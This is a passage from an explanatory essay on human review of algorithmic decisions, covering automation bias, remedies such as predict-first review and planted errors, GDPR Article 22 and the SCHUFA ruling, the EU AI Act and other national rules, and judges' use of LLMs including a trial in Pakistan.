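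One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its automated systems handed control back to the pilots in an emergency. People are bad at taking over at the last moment, especially when they have relied on automation until then. "Pilot error" describes part of what went wrong but leaves out the training and design that put the pilots in that position.

Green describes a case in which Detroit police arrested a Black man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. All three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

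The officers could have investigated before making an arrest, so they deserve some of the blame. But a tool that is wrong 24 times in 25 depends on officers to reject nearly everything it produces. The people who chose to rely on it that way made the larger decision, and disciplining two officers did not address that decision.

Removing all responsibility from reviewers would be a mistake too. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who had to answer to others showed less automation bias, and *Computer Says No* (2021) reports that people who feel accountable examine their decisions more thoroughly and consider more information. But a reviewer who expects punishment whenever an override turns out badly has a good reason to agree with the machine, because following an official recommendation is easier to defend. It seems better to hold her responsible for how she checked the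 case, and the agency responsible for whether its checks work.

### What makes review work better?

Making reviewers record their own view before they see the machine's is the remedy with the most direct experimental support. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested it in March 2019 with 1,156 people who predicted bail outcomes and 732 who predicted loan defaults. In the bail cases, showing people the score straight away closed 46% of the gap in accuracy between unaided people and the model. Having them predict first, then see the score and revise, closed 60%. A higher score raised people's predictions by different amounts depending on the defendant's race, and predicting first reduced that difference by about four-fifths.

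Even so, these participants did worse than the model alone. Some of their improvement came from practice, because seeing the model's answers on earlier cases improved their first guesses on later ones. The method also takes time, because the reviewer has to assess every file properly, and an agency that bought software to cut a three-hour task to five minutes will object to that. The method does leave a useful record, since anyone can compare the reviewer's first view with the final one and see how the model's answer affected the decision.

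In the same experiment, explaining which facts had raised or lowered a score did not make people more accurate. Telling them the true outcome after each case made them less accurate than people who saw only the score, because they began to guess close to 0% or 100%. The wider evidence on explanations is mixed. The 2024 pooled analysis found no effect. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI that explained itself, but that link may reflect other differences between the studies. A simple explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. The EDPS cites an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, in which incorrect recommendations with easily understood explanations led to worse choices.

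**Limiting caseloads.** If a reviewer needs half an hour to form an independent view of a file, she can review 14 files this way in a seven-hour day. If an agency sends her 60, she will sign the other 46 without forming her own view. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks increase overreliance on software, so a limit should help, but that evidence is indirect and doesn't show where to set the limit.

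More time may not be enough if the task stays the same. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked specialists in psychology and computer science to check an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the system was weak and concentrate on borderline cases.

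The formula supports that preference. Suppose 40 of the software's 50 errors in 1,000 cases are among 200 cases that it marks as uncertain. If the judge from the first example reviews only those 200, she corrects 12 errors and spoils about six correct outputs, which leaves about 44 errors, compared with 73 when she reviewed all 1,000. But this works only if the software marks the right cases, and the EDPS warns that automated systems often fail to recognise the limits of their own abilities.

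**Planting errors.** Airport security staff look at X-ray images all day and rarely see a weapon, so their attention drifts. Threat Image Projection inserts fictional weapons into the images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. An agency could similarly insert invented case files that contain a wrong recommendation. The EDPS also cites research in which exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias, though Green notes that training doesn't eliminate it.

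Nobody seems to have tested planted files on judges or benefits officials, but the files would be useful for measurement even if they didn't improve attention. An agency could use them to estimate *d*, which otherwise requires knowing which real outputs were wrong. It should also plant correct recommendations, or it will reward reviewers who object to everything. It would need to plant a fairly large number of errors, because a team that catches 15 of 50 could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere between about 17% and 43%. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, because they only include mistakes that somebody thought of.

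A published override rate alone gives little information about whether a judge's overrides reduce errors. The judge in the first example overrode 5.3% of outputs and raised the error rate to 7.3%. Another judge with the same override rate could lower the error rate to 1.3% by correcting 90% of the errors and wrongly overriding fewer than 1% of the correct outputs.

An override rate near zero is reasonable cause for suspicion, and breaking overrides down by race or by direction can reveal a pattern worth investigating. But an agency that treats a higher rate as proof of independence encourages staff to overrule correct outputs. It would do better to publish the rate with an independent check of a sample of cases, including some where the reviewer agreed with the machine. This is a sensible way to find out whether review works, but no experimental evidence shows that publication by itself improves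 it.

**Using independent reviewers.** The Joint Research Centre's experiment and Poland's experience give some indirect support to choosing reviewers from outside the body that uses the software. In the experiment, professionals tended to serve their employer's interests. In Poland, job centres used software between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the result, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. A reviewer whose manager cannot punish her for disagreeing is free to use what she knows, but she may know less about the work than an insider. Neither the experiment nor the Polish evidence compares outside reviewers with internal ones.

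Adding a second reviewer may also help, but the result depends on how the two votes combine. Suppose two judges like the one in the first example make mistakes independently. If either can override the machine alone, they correct 51% of its errors but spoil almost 8% of its correct outputs, and the error rate rises from the machine's own 5% to 9.9%. If both must agree to override it, they correct only 9% of its errors but spoil hardly any correct outputs, and the error rate falls slightly, to 4.7%.

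Neither arrangement is obviously right for bail, where the two kinds of error are unequal. A court could let either of two judges release a person the software would detain, but require both to agree before jailing someone the software would release.

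## What do data protection and AI laws require of the human?

Whether a reviewer catches a machine's errors depends on her information, time and freedom to disagree. Many laws start with the simpler question of whether a human took a real part in the decision. Suppose a benefits officer approves 200 software recommendations in a seven-hour day, some to pay a claimant and some to stop paying. She has about two minutes for each and the power to reject any of them. Her name is on all 200 decisions, but European, British, Canadian and American rules differ on whether she made them and how much that matters.

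### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. To apply it, a lawyer would work through four questions:

1. Has somebody, or something, made a decision about this person?
2. Does the decision rest solely on automated processing?
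3. Does it have legal effects for the person, or affect them in a similarly significant way?
4. If so, does an exception apply, and are the required safeguards in place?

EU data protection authorities say in their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018) that an agency cannot escape the article merely by having somebody sign. In applying the word "solely" in the second question, they count a human's involvement only if she has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. If she routinely applies the machine's output without any actual influence on the result, they still consider the decision solely automated.

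The guidelines don't bind courts, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reasoned similarly in 2023. Uber had shut drivers out of its app on suspicion of fraud and said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that the staff's role in these decisions was little more than symbolic.

The third question is easy to answer in the benefits officer's case, because the guidelines list denial of a child or housing benefit as an example of a legal effect. It is harder to answer for a tool that only chooses whom to investigate. The Dutch childcare affair showed that this choice can do serious harm before any official makes a formal decision.

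Under the three exceptions in Article 22, an organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Where it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards, which Article 22 doesn't list. A recital (a passage in the preamble that guides interpretation but creates no duties of its own) recommends human intervention there too. A person whose loan application a program rejects therefore has a firmer right to reach a human than a person whose benefits a program stops under a statute.

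There are tighter limits on using sensitive data, such as data about health, which matters for disability benefits.

Police and criminal courts fall under a separate law, Directive 2016/680. It requires EU countries to prohibit solely automated decisions with adverse legal effects unless a law authorises them and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. If the arrest in the bail example had happened in Europe, the man would have to rely on the national law that implements this directive.

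### When a score is already the decision

In credit scoring, one organisation often calculates a score and another decides what to do with it. In *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice of the EU had to rule on which of them makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a poor score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, arguing that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

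The Court ruled against SCHUFA in December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Its main reason was that the narrower reading would leave the applicant unable to enforce Article 22 against either the lender or SCHUFA. The lender could say that a human had made its decision, and it couldn't explain the score anyway. SCHUFA could explain the score but would say that it had decided nothing. The Court also held that the article prohibits such decisions in principle, so a person doesn't have to object first.

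The judgment doesn't define "draws strongly". The Court relied on a German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, which measures how often the lender's decisions agreed with the score. As in the bail trials in Wisconsin and Utah, agreement can overstate a score's influence, since the lender might have refused many of the same people without it. But an applicant may be able to prove agreement from the lender's records, while only the lender could run the experiment needed to prove influence.

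By that measure, the US immigration tool's advice to detain would probably count as the decision if European law applied, because officers almost never rejected it. The case would be much weaker for the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, since commissioners departed from it in about a quarter of cases.

An awkward consequence of *SCHUFA* is that the legal status of a score depends on what the buyer does with it. An agency that sells the same score to two lenders may be making decisions about one lender's applicants and only informing the other lender. The case concerned contracts and a score from a separate company, but the Court's broad reading of "decision" doesn't depend on either fact, so the argument should extend to a score that a private supplier sells to a benefits office. If the office runs its own tool, the same body scores and decides, so there is no gap in protection between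 the two steps, and the issue is again whether the officer had any real influence.

The Court made the right to an explanation more useful in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the protected information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation. Eric Loomis had no such right in Wisconsin, and the weights COMPAS used to score him stayed secret.

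### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to change Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The existing article gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, with three exceptions. The Commission's version instead allowed such decisions, but only in those three situations. It also loosened the contract exception, letting a company treat automation as necessary even where a human could make the same decision.

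EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that the first change turned a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The two versions logically permit the same decisions, because "not unless" and "only if" are equivalent. The objection still has some merit, because courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly, and a person can more easily invoke a right than complain that a company has failed to meet a condition.

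The second change would matter more in practice. Under the 2018 guidelines, a company has to consider whether a less intrusive method would work. Their example is an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and may be unable to find suitable candidates without automation. Today, a lender with 200 applications a day and enough staff to read them would struggle to argue that it needs automation. Under the Commission's wording, having enough staff would no longer count against the lender.

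National governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council of the EU, changed course twice. The Council's first draft, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), came out on 20 February and deleted the entire amendment, as EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* and a German news report, *Datenschutz-Reform*, both recorded at the time.

About two months after the deletion, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note dated 17 April, announced that the amendment was back in a milder form. The article would keep the right not to be subject to automated decisions, with its three exceptions unchanged. The looser test of necessity, under which a company need not show that only a machine could make the decision, moved to recital 38.

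The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft dated 21 May, states explicitly that the fact that a human could also make a decision doesn't stop a company from automating it. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a presidency note dated 11 June, lists no further change to the article or the recital. So the governments had restored the prohibition in the article while keeping most of what the Commission wanted for contracts. Since a recital cannot override the article it explains, companies that relied on the recital would still run some risk in court.

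The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Two fairly detailed summaries, Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) and the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, cover personal data, research, cookies and breach reporting. Neither mentions Article 22, so they don't show whether the Council kept the June wording.

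The June draft had no separate article on processing personal data for AI, but the October text has one, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, which draws on an account by privacy campaigners.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament had not adopted a position when the Council agreed its text, and Lewis Silkin reports that EU leaders want to finish by the end of 2027. Until the law changes, Article 22 applies as passed in 2016. The dispute matters less to the benefits officer than to lenders, insurers and employers, because a public agency doesn't pay benefits under a contract. The agency needs a law that authorises automation, and neither the Commission's proposal nor the Council's drafts up to June would have removed that requirement.

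### What the AI Act adds

Article 22 starts with a decision about a person. The EU's AI Act of 2024 starts with a product and asks what its maker intends it for. If the use is on a list of high-risk purposes, the makers of the system and the organisations that use it have duties, whether or not a human makes the final decision. The list includes:

- **Justice:** systems that help a court to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to the facts of a case.
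- **Policing:** systems that assess a person's risk of offending, reoffending or becoming a victim of crime, or that evaluate the reliability of evidence.
- **Migration:** systems that assess the risks posed by people who want to enter the EU, or that help officials to examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits.
- **Benefits:** systems that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them.

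Much of the software on the EU AI Act's high-risk list is advisory, so the Act covers tools that fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR when a human plays a real part in the decision. The list has no entry for child protection, so a screening tool like Allegheny County's would have to fit under another heading.

The Act exempts systems that do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and don't materially influence the outcome, unless they profile people. The exemption might cover software that only gathers the bail judge's file, but it would not cover a risk score.

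The AI Act's definition of AI leaves a less obvious gap. It covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and a recital excludes those that only carry out rules written by people. The averaging formula behind Robodebt would therefore probably fall outside the Act, although it did more harm than most machine-learning tools. Article 22 of the GDPR makes no such distinction and would apply to the formula.

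Article 14 of the Act deals with human oversight. The maker must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system

The organisation using the system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each output before it takes effect. In Baum and Laux's terms, either a switch or a gate can satisfy it. The Act therefore wouldn't stop an agency from fully automating its benefits decisions. Whether the agency may do so depends on Article 22 of the GDPR and national law.

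The Act does require human confirmation before action in one case, remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by matching faces on camera footage against a database. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone may act on it. Separate verification matters because a second checker who only glances at the first one's conclusion will let through most of the same false matches.

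The rule has a large exception. EU or national lawmakers may drop the requirement for a second checker in policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. In those fields, a false match is most likely to lead to someone losing their liberty. Under a law that used this exception, police could have arrested the Detroit man on the same plainly wrong match.

For courts, recital 61 of the EU AI Act states that AI may support judges' decision-making but should not replace it, and that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". This is the clearest statement of the advisory rule in EU law, but it is in the preamble, which is not binding. The binding articles classify court software as high-risk and regulate it, but they don't forbid a country from letting software decide a case.

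Under the Act, anyone who suffers a significant adverse effect from a decision based on a high-risk system's output can also ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers most of the high-risk systems the Act lists, and it applies whether a person or a machine made the decision. Our benefits officer's claimants could use it even if she had studied every file.

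### When the AI Act's duties begin

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025, in a separate part of the Omnibus package, the Commission proposed delaying them and making the new date conditional. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* explains that both the Council and the Parliament preferred fixed dates: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in justice, policing, migration and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

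The postponement is now law. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council gave final approval on 29 June. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks legislation, the regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

One of the Act's bans, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits using only a profile or an assessment of someone's personality to predict that they will commit a crime. It doesn't cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime, so many of the scores that courts use after an arrest can fall outside it.

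### The United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which have been in force since February 2026. The new articles define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful.

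The definition is stricter than the old wording, but less depends on it. An organisation may now automate most significant decisions without showing that a contract, a law or consent permits it. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The old restrictions survive mainly for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. (Police have a parallel set of rules.)

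An agency that pays housing benefit could therefore remove the officer and offer these safeguards instead. That is more honest than keeping an officer who only signs off on the machine's decisions, and it may protect claimants better if they can reach someone with time to review their case. But claimants would have to ask for that review, and no human would ever look at the case of someone who didn't open the letter or didn't understand it. This is how many people were charged for debts they didn't owe under Australia's Robodebt scheme. Disability benefits would be harder to automate because they depend on health data.

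### Canada

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making is a government policy, not a statute. It binds most federal departments but not provinces or courts. The Treasury Board, which manages federal administration, introduced it in 2019 and last revised it in June 2025, giving departments a year to make existing systems comply.

The Directive applies to technology that assists officials as well as technology that replaces them. Before using a system, a department answers a long questionnaire about its purpose, its data and the people it affects. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels. At the two lower levels, software may decide without direct human involvement. At the two higher levels, humans must intervene at specified points and a human must make the final decision.

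This approach matches the human's role to the stakes, which Article 22 does only crudely. It is weakest on the final decision. The Directive requires departments to train staff to review and explain what the system does, and the questionnaire asks whether the department will log overrides. But the Directive sets no minimum time per case and includes no test of whether the official made up her own mind. A department could give an officer two minutes per file to use a high-impact system and still record her as the decision-maker.

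### The United States

The United States has no general law like the GDPR. The main guidance for federal agencies is M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights or access to government services. A system can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid the rules just by having a person sign off.

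Agencies had until April 2026 to bring such systems up to minimum standards or stop using them. They must test each system before use, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. People harmed by a decision should be able to get a timely human review where appropriate. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements, for instance if they would unacceptably impede critical operations. The memorandum gives individuals no right to sue, and it doesn't bind the states, which run many American benefits programmes.

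State laws vary widely. California's regulations on automated decision-making, issued under its consumer privacy law, contain one of the most precise definitions of human involvement anywhere. The person must:

1. know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
2. review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

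If no one does all three, the business counts as using automated decision-making technology. For significant decisions, such as those about lending, housing, jobs and health care, it must then give notice beforehand, explain the technology on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. The regulations took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using the technology have until 1 January 2027 to meet these requirements. The regulations don't apply to government agencies, so California requires more of a person who reviews a loan application than of one who reviews a benefit claim.

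### Did the officer decide 200 cases?

Suppose the officer reads only the recommendation and a one-paragraph summary, and that she has not rejected one for months.

| Rules | Does she count as the human decision-maker? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No, because she has no actual influence | The agency needs a law that authorises automation and protects claimants |
| EU AI Act | The duties don't depend on it | From December 2027, the agency must give her training, authority and support |
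| UK Act of 2025 | Probably not, because her involvement isn't meaningful | The agency must offer notice, comment, human intervention and a way to contest, with stricter limits on health data |
| Canadian Directive | Yes, on paper | That satisfies the final-decision rule at the two higher levels, and the lower levels need no human |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | The duties don't depend on it | A federal agency must test and monitor the system and provide oversight |
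| California's regulations | No, because she doesn't analyse other relevant information | Nothing for a public agency, but a business would owe notice, an explanation and usually an opt-out |

An officer who handles 200 recommendations may still be deciding some of the cases herself. Suppose 170 of the recommendations are to pay a claimant in full, and she spends a minute on each. She then has 250 minutes for the other 30, or more than eight minutes for each person who stands to lose money. If she opens those files and sometimes reverses the recommendation, she has a good claim to be the decision-maker in the cases where it matters most. The full payments might still count as solely automated, but few of those claimants would have a reason to complain.

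A claimant usually can't see any of this. The decision letter carries the officer's name in both versions, and the agency holds the records that would tell them apart, such as how long she had each file open and how often she disagreed with the tool. In the first version, the GDPR also gives the agency a reason to keep her on, because it doesn't need a law authorising automation if a regulator accepts that she decided. The AI Act and the American memorandum give it much less reason to pretend that she decides, because the tool has to meet the same standards with or without her.

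American claimants have an older protection that doesn't depend on how the officer is classified. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state may not end a person's welfare payments without first offering a hearing before an impartial decision-maker, who must give reasons based on the evidence presented there. Even if software recommended all 200 outcomes and the officer signed them unread, the state would have to keep paying any welfare recipient who asked for a hearing until someone had heard her case.

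## How far may judges rely on AI to decide a case?

Judges face a harder version of the benefits officer's problem because people expect a ruling to contain the judge's own reasoning. In a random-sample survey of US federal judges, 61.6% had used AI for some of their work, though only 5.4% used it daily.

Most of the newer tools are LLMs, which can do more than produce a risk score. A bail judge can ask an LLM to summarise the defendant's record, then to suggest whether to detain him, then to write the order with reasons. Each answer arrives within seconds, and she can move from the first request to the third without noticing that she is no longer making the decision herself.

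### What do judges use AI for?

Some courts have built drafting tools for common types of case. The local court in Frankfurt has tested software that suggests passages for judgments on delayed flights, and Taiwan's judicial authorities developed a tool that drafts judgments in routine criminal cases such as drunk driving. A passenger's compensation depends mainly on the length of the flight and the delay, so a judge can check a draft against a few facts. A proposed criminal sentence is harder to check, because the judge has to consider other sentences she could impose that the software didn't propose.

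Chinese courts have gone further, using software to support sentencing, though a judge keeps the final word. *Smart Courts*, an editorial in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, reports that they also use machine learning to draft documents and check verdicts for errors. Although the check comes after the judge has decided, it may pull her sentences towards the average if she has to justify those the software flags as unusual but not others.

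Baroness Carr, the head of the judiciary in England and Wales, told a parliamentary committee in June 2026 that the aim was "AI doing the laundry so that judges can do the art", according to Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026). She also said that many judges find submissions from people without lawyers shorter and easier to follow when AI has helped write them.

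Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment in 2023. According to Legal Cheek, he said he already knew the answer and could tell whether the text was acceptable. He now uploads finished judgments to the judiciary's secure chatbot to check for inconsistencies and unclear passages. Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026) reports that he hinted that letting AI write rulings from scratch would go too far. In both uses, Birss had done the thinking first, so he could check the output against his own work. A judge who asks about an area of law she doesn't know is much less able to check the answer.

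### A trial with 1,559 judges in Pakistan

The most detailed evidence about judges' use of an LLM comes from a randomised trial that Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash ran with Pakistan's judiciary (*Courts of Tomorrow*, 2026). They built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge types a question, the system searches about 129,000 rulings and statutes by keyword and gives the model the ten passages that match best. The answer includes footnotes that the judge can open to read the sources.

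About half of Pakistan's trial judges took part. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups:

| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work | 56 | 212 |
| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law | 10 | 25 |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law | – | – |

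The targeted course consisted of six 90-minute lectures and practical assignments. It taught judges to check answers against the sources and warned them about invented citations. Judges who had the same chatbot without this course used it far less.

Mehmood and colleagues also classified the judges' prompts. In nearly 60%, the judge wanted information, such as an explanation of a legal concept or a procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already reached a conclusion and wanted help with the text. In the remaining fifth, the judge asked the chatbot to do a substantial part of the judging, by assessing which decision was right, supplying the reasoning, or writing an opinion or order with little input.

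The researchers conclude that judges did not treat JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker. That fairly describes most prompts, but a fifth is a large share. At that rate, a judge who sent 212 prompts would have made about 42 such requests. The prompts don't show what judges did with the answers. Some may have wanted to test a view they had already formed, while others may have pasted the answer into the order.

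Targeted training led judges to use LLMs more for improving and summarising text and less for open legal questions, where an LLM is more likely to invent something and the judge needs longer to check its answer. The training also seems to have encouraged judges to decide first and then ask the chatbot to carry out the decision. A short course can therefore affect whether the judge or the chatbot decides, which few rules for judges do directly.

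### Did JudgeGPT help courts to decide more cases?

Pakistan publishes the number of resolved cases by district rather than by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues compared changes in that number between districts where more or fewer judges had received JudgeGPT and targeted training in March 2024. They estimate that a district where about 20% of judges had received both resolved 1,848 more cases a year, a gain of 6.3% of the average.

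That is surprisingly large, because if those 20% of judges produced the whole gain, each must have resolved nearly a third more cases. Yet judges with targeted training sent only a little over 200 prompts each in their first 40 weeks. An average judge in the trial decides about 1,060 cases in that time, or roughly five cases for every prompt. It is hard to see how such light use could save so much time, even though a good answer can save a judge an afternoon.

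Part of the gain may come from the course itself. The control group did not start its own course until February 2025, after the period the district figures cover, so those figures can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the training or the motivation that came with it. The most engaged 1% of judges in each course could win a trip to a symposium in Zurich. Judges also volunteered for the programme, and districts with keener judges may have had more of them in the first group.

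Appeals per resolved case did not rise, which counts against the worry that judges were simply rushing. These were appeals within the district courts, though. Rulings by higher courts would be better evidence of whether the original decisions were right, but they may take years.

The researchers also had GPT compare opinions each judge wrote before and after the course. It chose the later opinion in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group. Because a GPT model might be biased towards prose that another GPT model has polished, two Pakistani lawyers checked a sample without knowing which opinion was which. Their combined view agreed with GPT's choice 70.6% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. The improvement in writing may well be real, but a clear and well-organised opinion can still reach the wrong result.

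By the follow-up survey, 55% of judges in the control group, who had no access to JudgeGPT, called themselves frequent users of generative AI. Before the trial, only about a quarter of all participants were familiar with LLMs. A court that declines to provide a tool should therefore expect its judges to use public ones, which may not be linked to national case law and may not keep case papers confidential.

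### What do official rules reserve for the judge?

The UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, an independent expert who reports to UN bodies, supported a right to a human judge in a 2025 report to the General Assembly. The Rapporteur also called for judges to remain responsible for the use of AI and to be trained in it, as Mehmood and colleagues note. UNESCO's 2025 guidelines for courts and tribunals likewise treat AI as support for judges, not a replacement. Neither document binds national courts.

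Italy's Law 132/2025 reserves to the judge every decision on the interpretation and application of the law, the assessment of facts and evidence, and the orders that follow. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this rule applies even if a decision is not "solely" automated, so a court could not let software decide and offer a human review afterwards. But the law is clearer about who must decide than about how. A judge who reads an LLM's assessment of the evidence and adopts it has still formally made the assessment.

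India's Supreme Court has proposed more detailed limits in draft regulations that its AI committee published for consultation in June 2026. The official notice, the Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026), lists human primacy first among the draft's principles. Rediff's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026) quotes the central rule, under which AI works "solely in an assistive capacity" and the human judge is the "determinative authority" in every decision.

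The draft would also stop judges from using some tools that only advise. According to Financial Express' *Supreme Court moves to ringfence justice from AI risks*, it prohibits using AI to produce risk scores, assess flight risk, predict reoffending, determine bail eligibility or judge the credibility of witnesses. It would therefore bar an Indian court from using an AI tool to score the man in the bail example, even if the judge ignored half the tool's recommendations. American courts have spent years trying to limit how much weight judges give such scores. The Indian draft avoids that problem by barring the scores altogether, but courts would also lose any benefit from a good one.

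Judges could still use AI for research, translation, summaries and help with drafting. Hindustan Times' *What Supreme Court's proposed regulations for AI use in courts mean* reports that the draft creates a presumption in favour of responsible adoption. But the draft bars opaque systems in matters that affect legal rights or personal liberty. Read literally, this ban could rule out LLMs for most of the permitted tasks, since nobody can fully explain how an LLM reaches its output and nearly every court case affects somebody's legal rights. The final text will have to specify which uses the ban covers.

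Under the draft, a judge could not excuse a plainly wrong decision by blaming the AI. Courts would also keep a register of approved systems and a database of incidents. None of this is in force. India's chief justice still called the regulations a draft on 1 October (ETV Bharat, *AI May Support Judicial Process, But Can Never Replace Judges*, 2026), and so did the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) in late November.

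### Can a judge verify everything she uses?

The newest official position comes from England and Wales. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (9 October 2026) calls its approach "cautious but positive" and commits the courts to using AI to support judges without replacing them. AI may not determine the outcome of a case. Scottish Legal News' *England* explains that it also may not displace the judge's reasoning, assessment of the evidence or discretion. Judges may use only approved tools, which must store data in the UK and have no web access. A central steering group must assess each new product or use.

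The statement adds to guidance from October 2025. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), which announced that guidance, stressed that judges are personally responsible for everything produced in their name.

A ban on letting AI replace the judge's reasoning goes further than Italy's law, because it covers how she reaches a decision as well as who makes it. It is also harder to enforce, because a judge may believe that she reasoned for herself when an LLM's summary had already led her to the answer.

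The statement's main safeguard is that the judge must review, verify and approve every AI output she uses. This works well for a citation, which she can look up in a minute, but badly for a summary of 2,000 pages of evidence. The only sure way to find out what the summary left out is to read the evidence, which defeats the summary's purpose. In practice, a judge will probably use the summary to decide which passages are important enough to check. The courts seem aware of this difficulty, since their pilots have examined how much human checking different uses require.

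HMCTS, the court service, promises in *using artificial intelligence to improve justice services* (2026) that AI will not make decisions where human oversight is essential to administering justice fairly and protecting judicial independence. Almost anyone could agree with this principle because it leaves open which decisions require that oversight.

### Vos's argument for consent

Sir Geoffrey Vos has given the fullest argument by a senior judge about where the limit should be. He spoke as Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, and he is no opponent of the technology. He thinks that lawyers and judges must embrace it, and that people who reject it because it makes mistakes often forget how many mistakes humans make. The argument in Vos (2026), in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, a lecture in Sydney in August,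 runs roughly like this:

1. Software will in time decide many cases at least as reliably as judges do, and much faster and more cheaply.
2. Some people will therefore choose a machine's decision, and there is no reason of principle to stop capable commercial parties from doing so.
3. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal", and an AI can probably never be one.
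4. Courts should therefore not impose a machine's judgment on anyone who hasn't freely given fully informed consent.

Vos cites eBay as evidence that people will accept the second step. The company handles 60 million disputes a year and reportedly resolves 90% of them without a human. He expects courts to start with calculations such as damages for personal injury or the value of shares in a shareholder dispute.

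The third step is the least secure. Vos acknowledges that some people disagree with it, and he proposed it in a lecture, not a judgment. If the worry about independence is that a ministry could alter the software, giving a court control of the software would largely resolve it. That would still leave open whether a machine can be a "tribunal" at all. The drafters of the Convention had no reason to consider that question, so a court could reasonably answer it either way.

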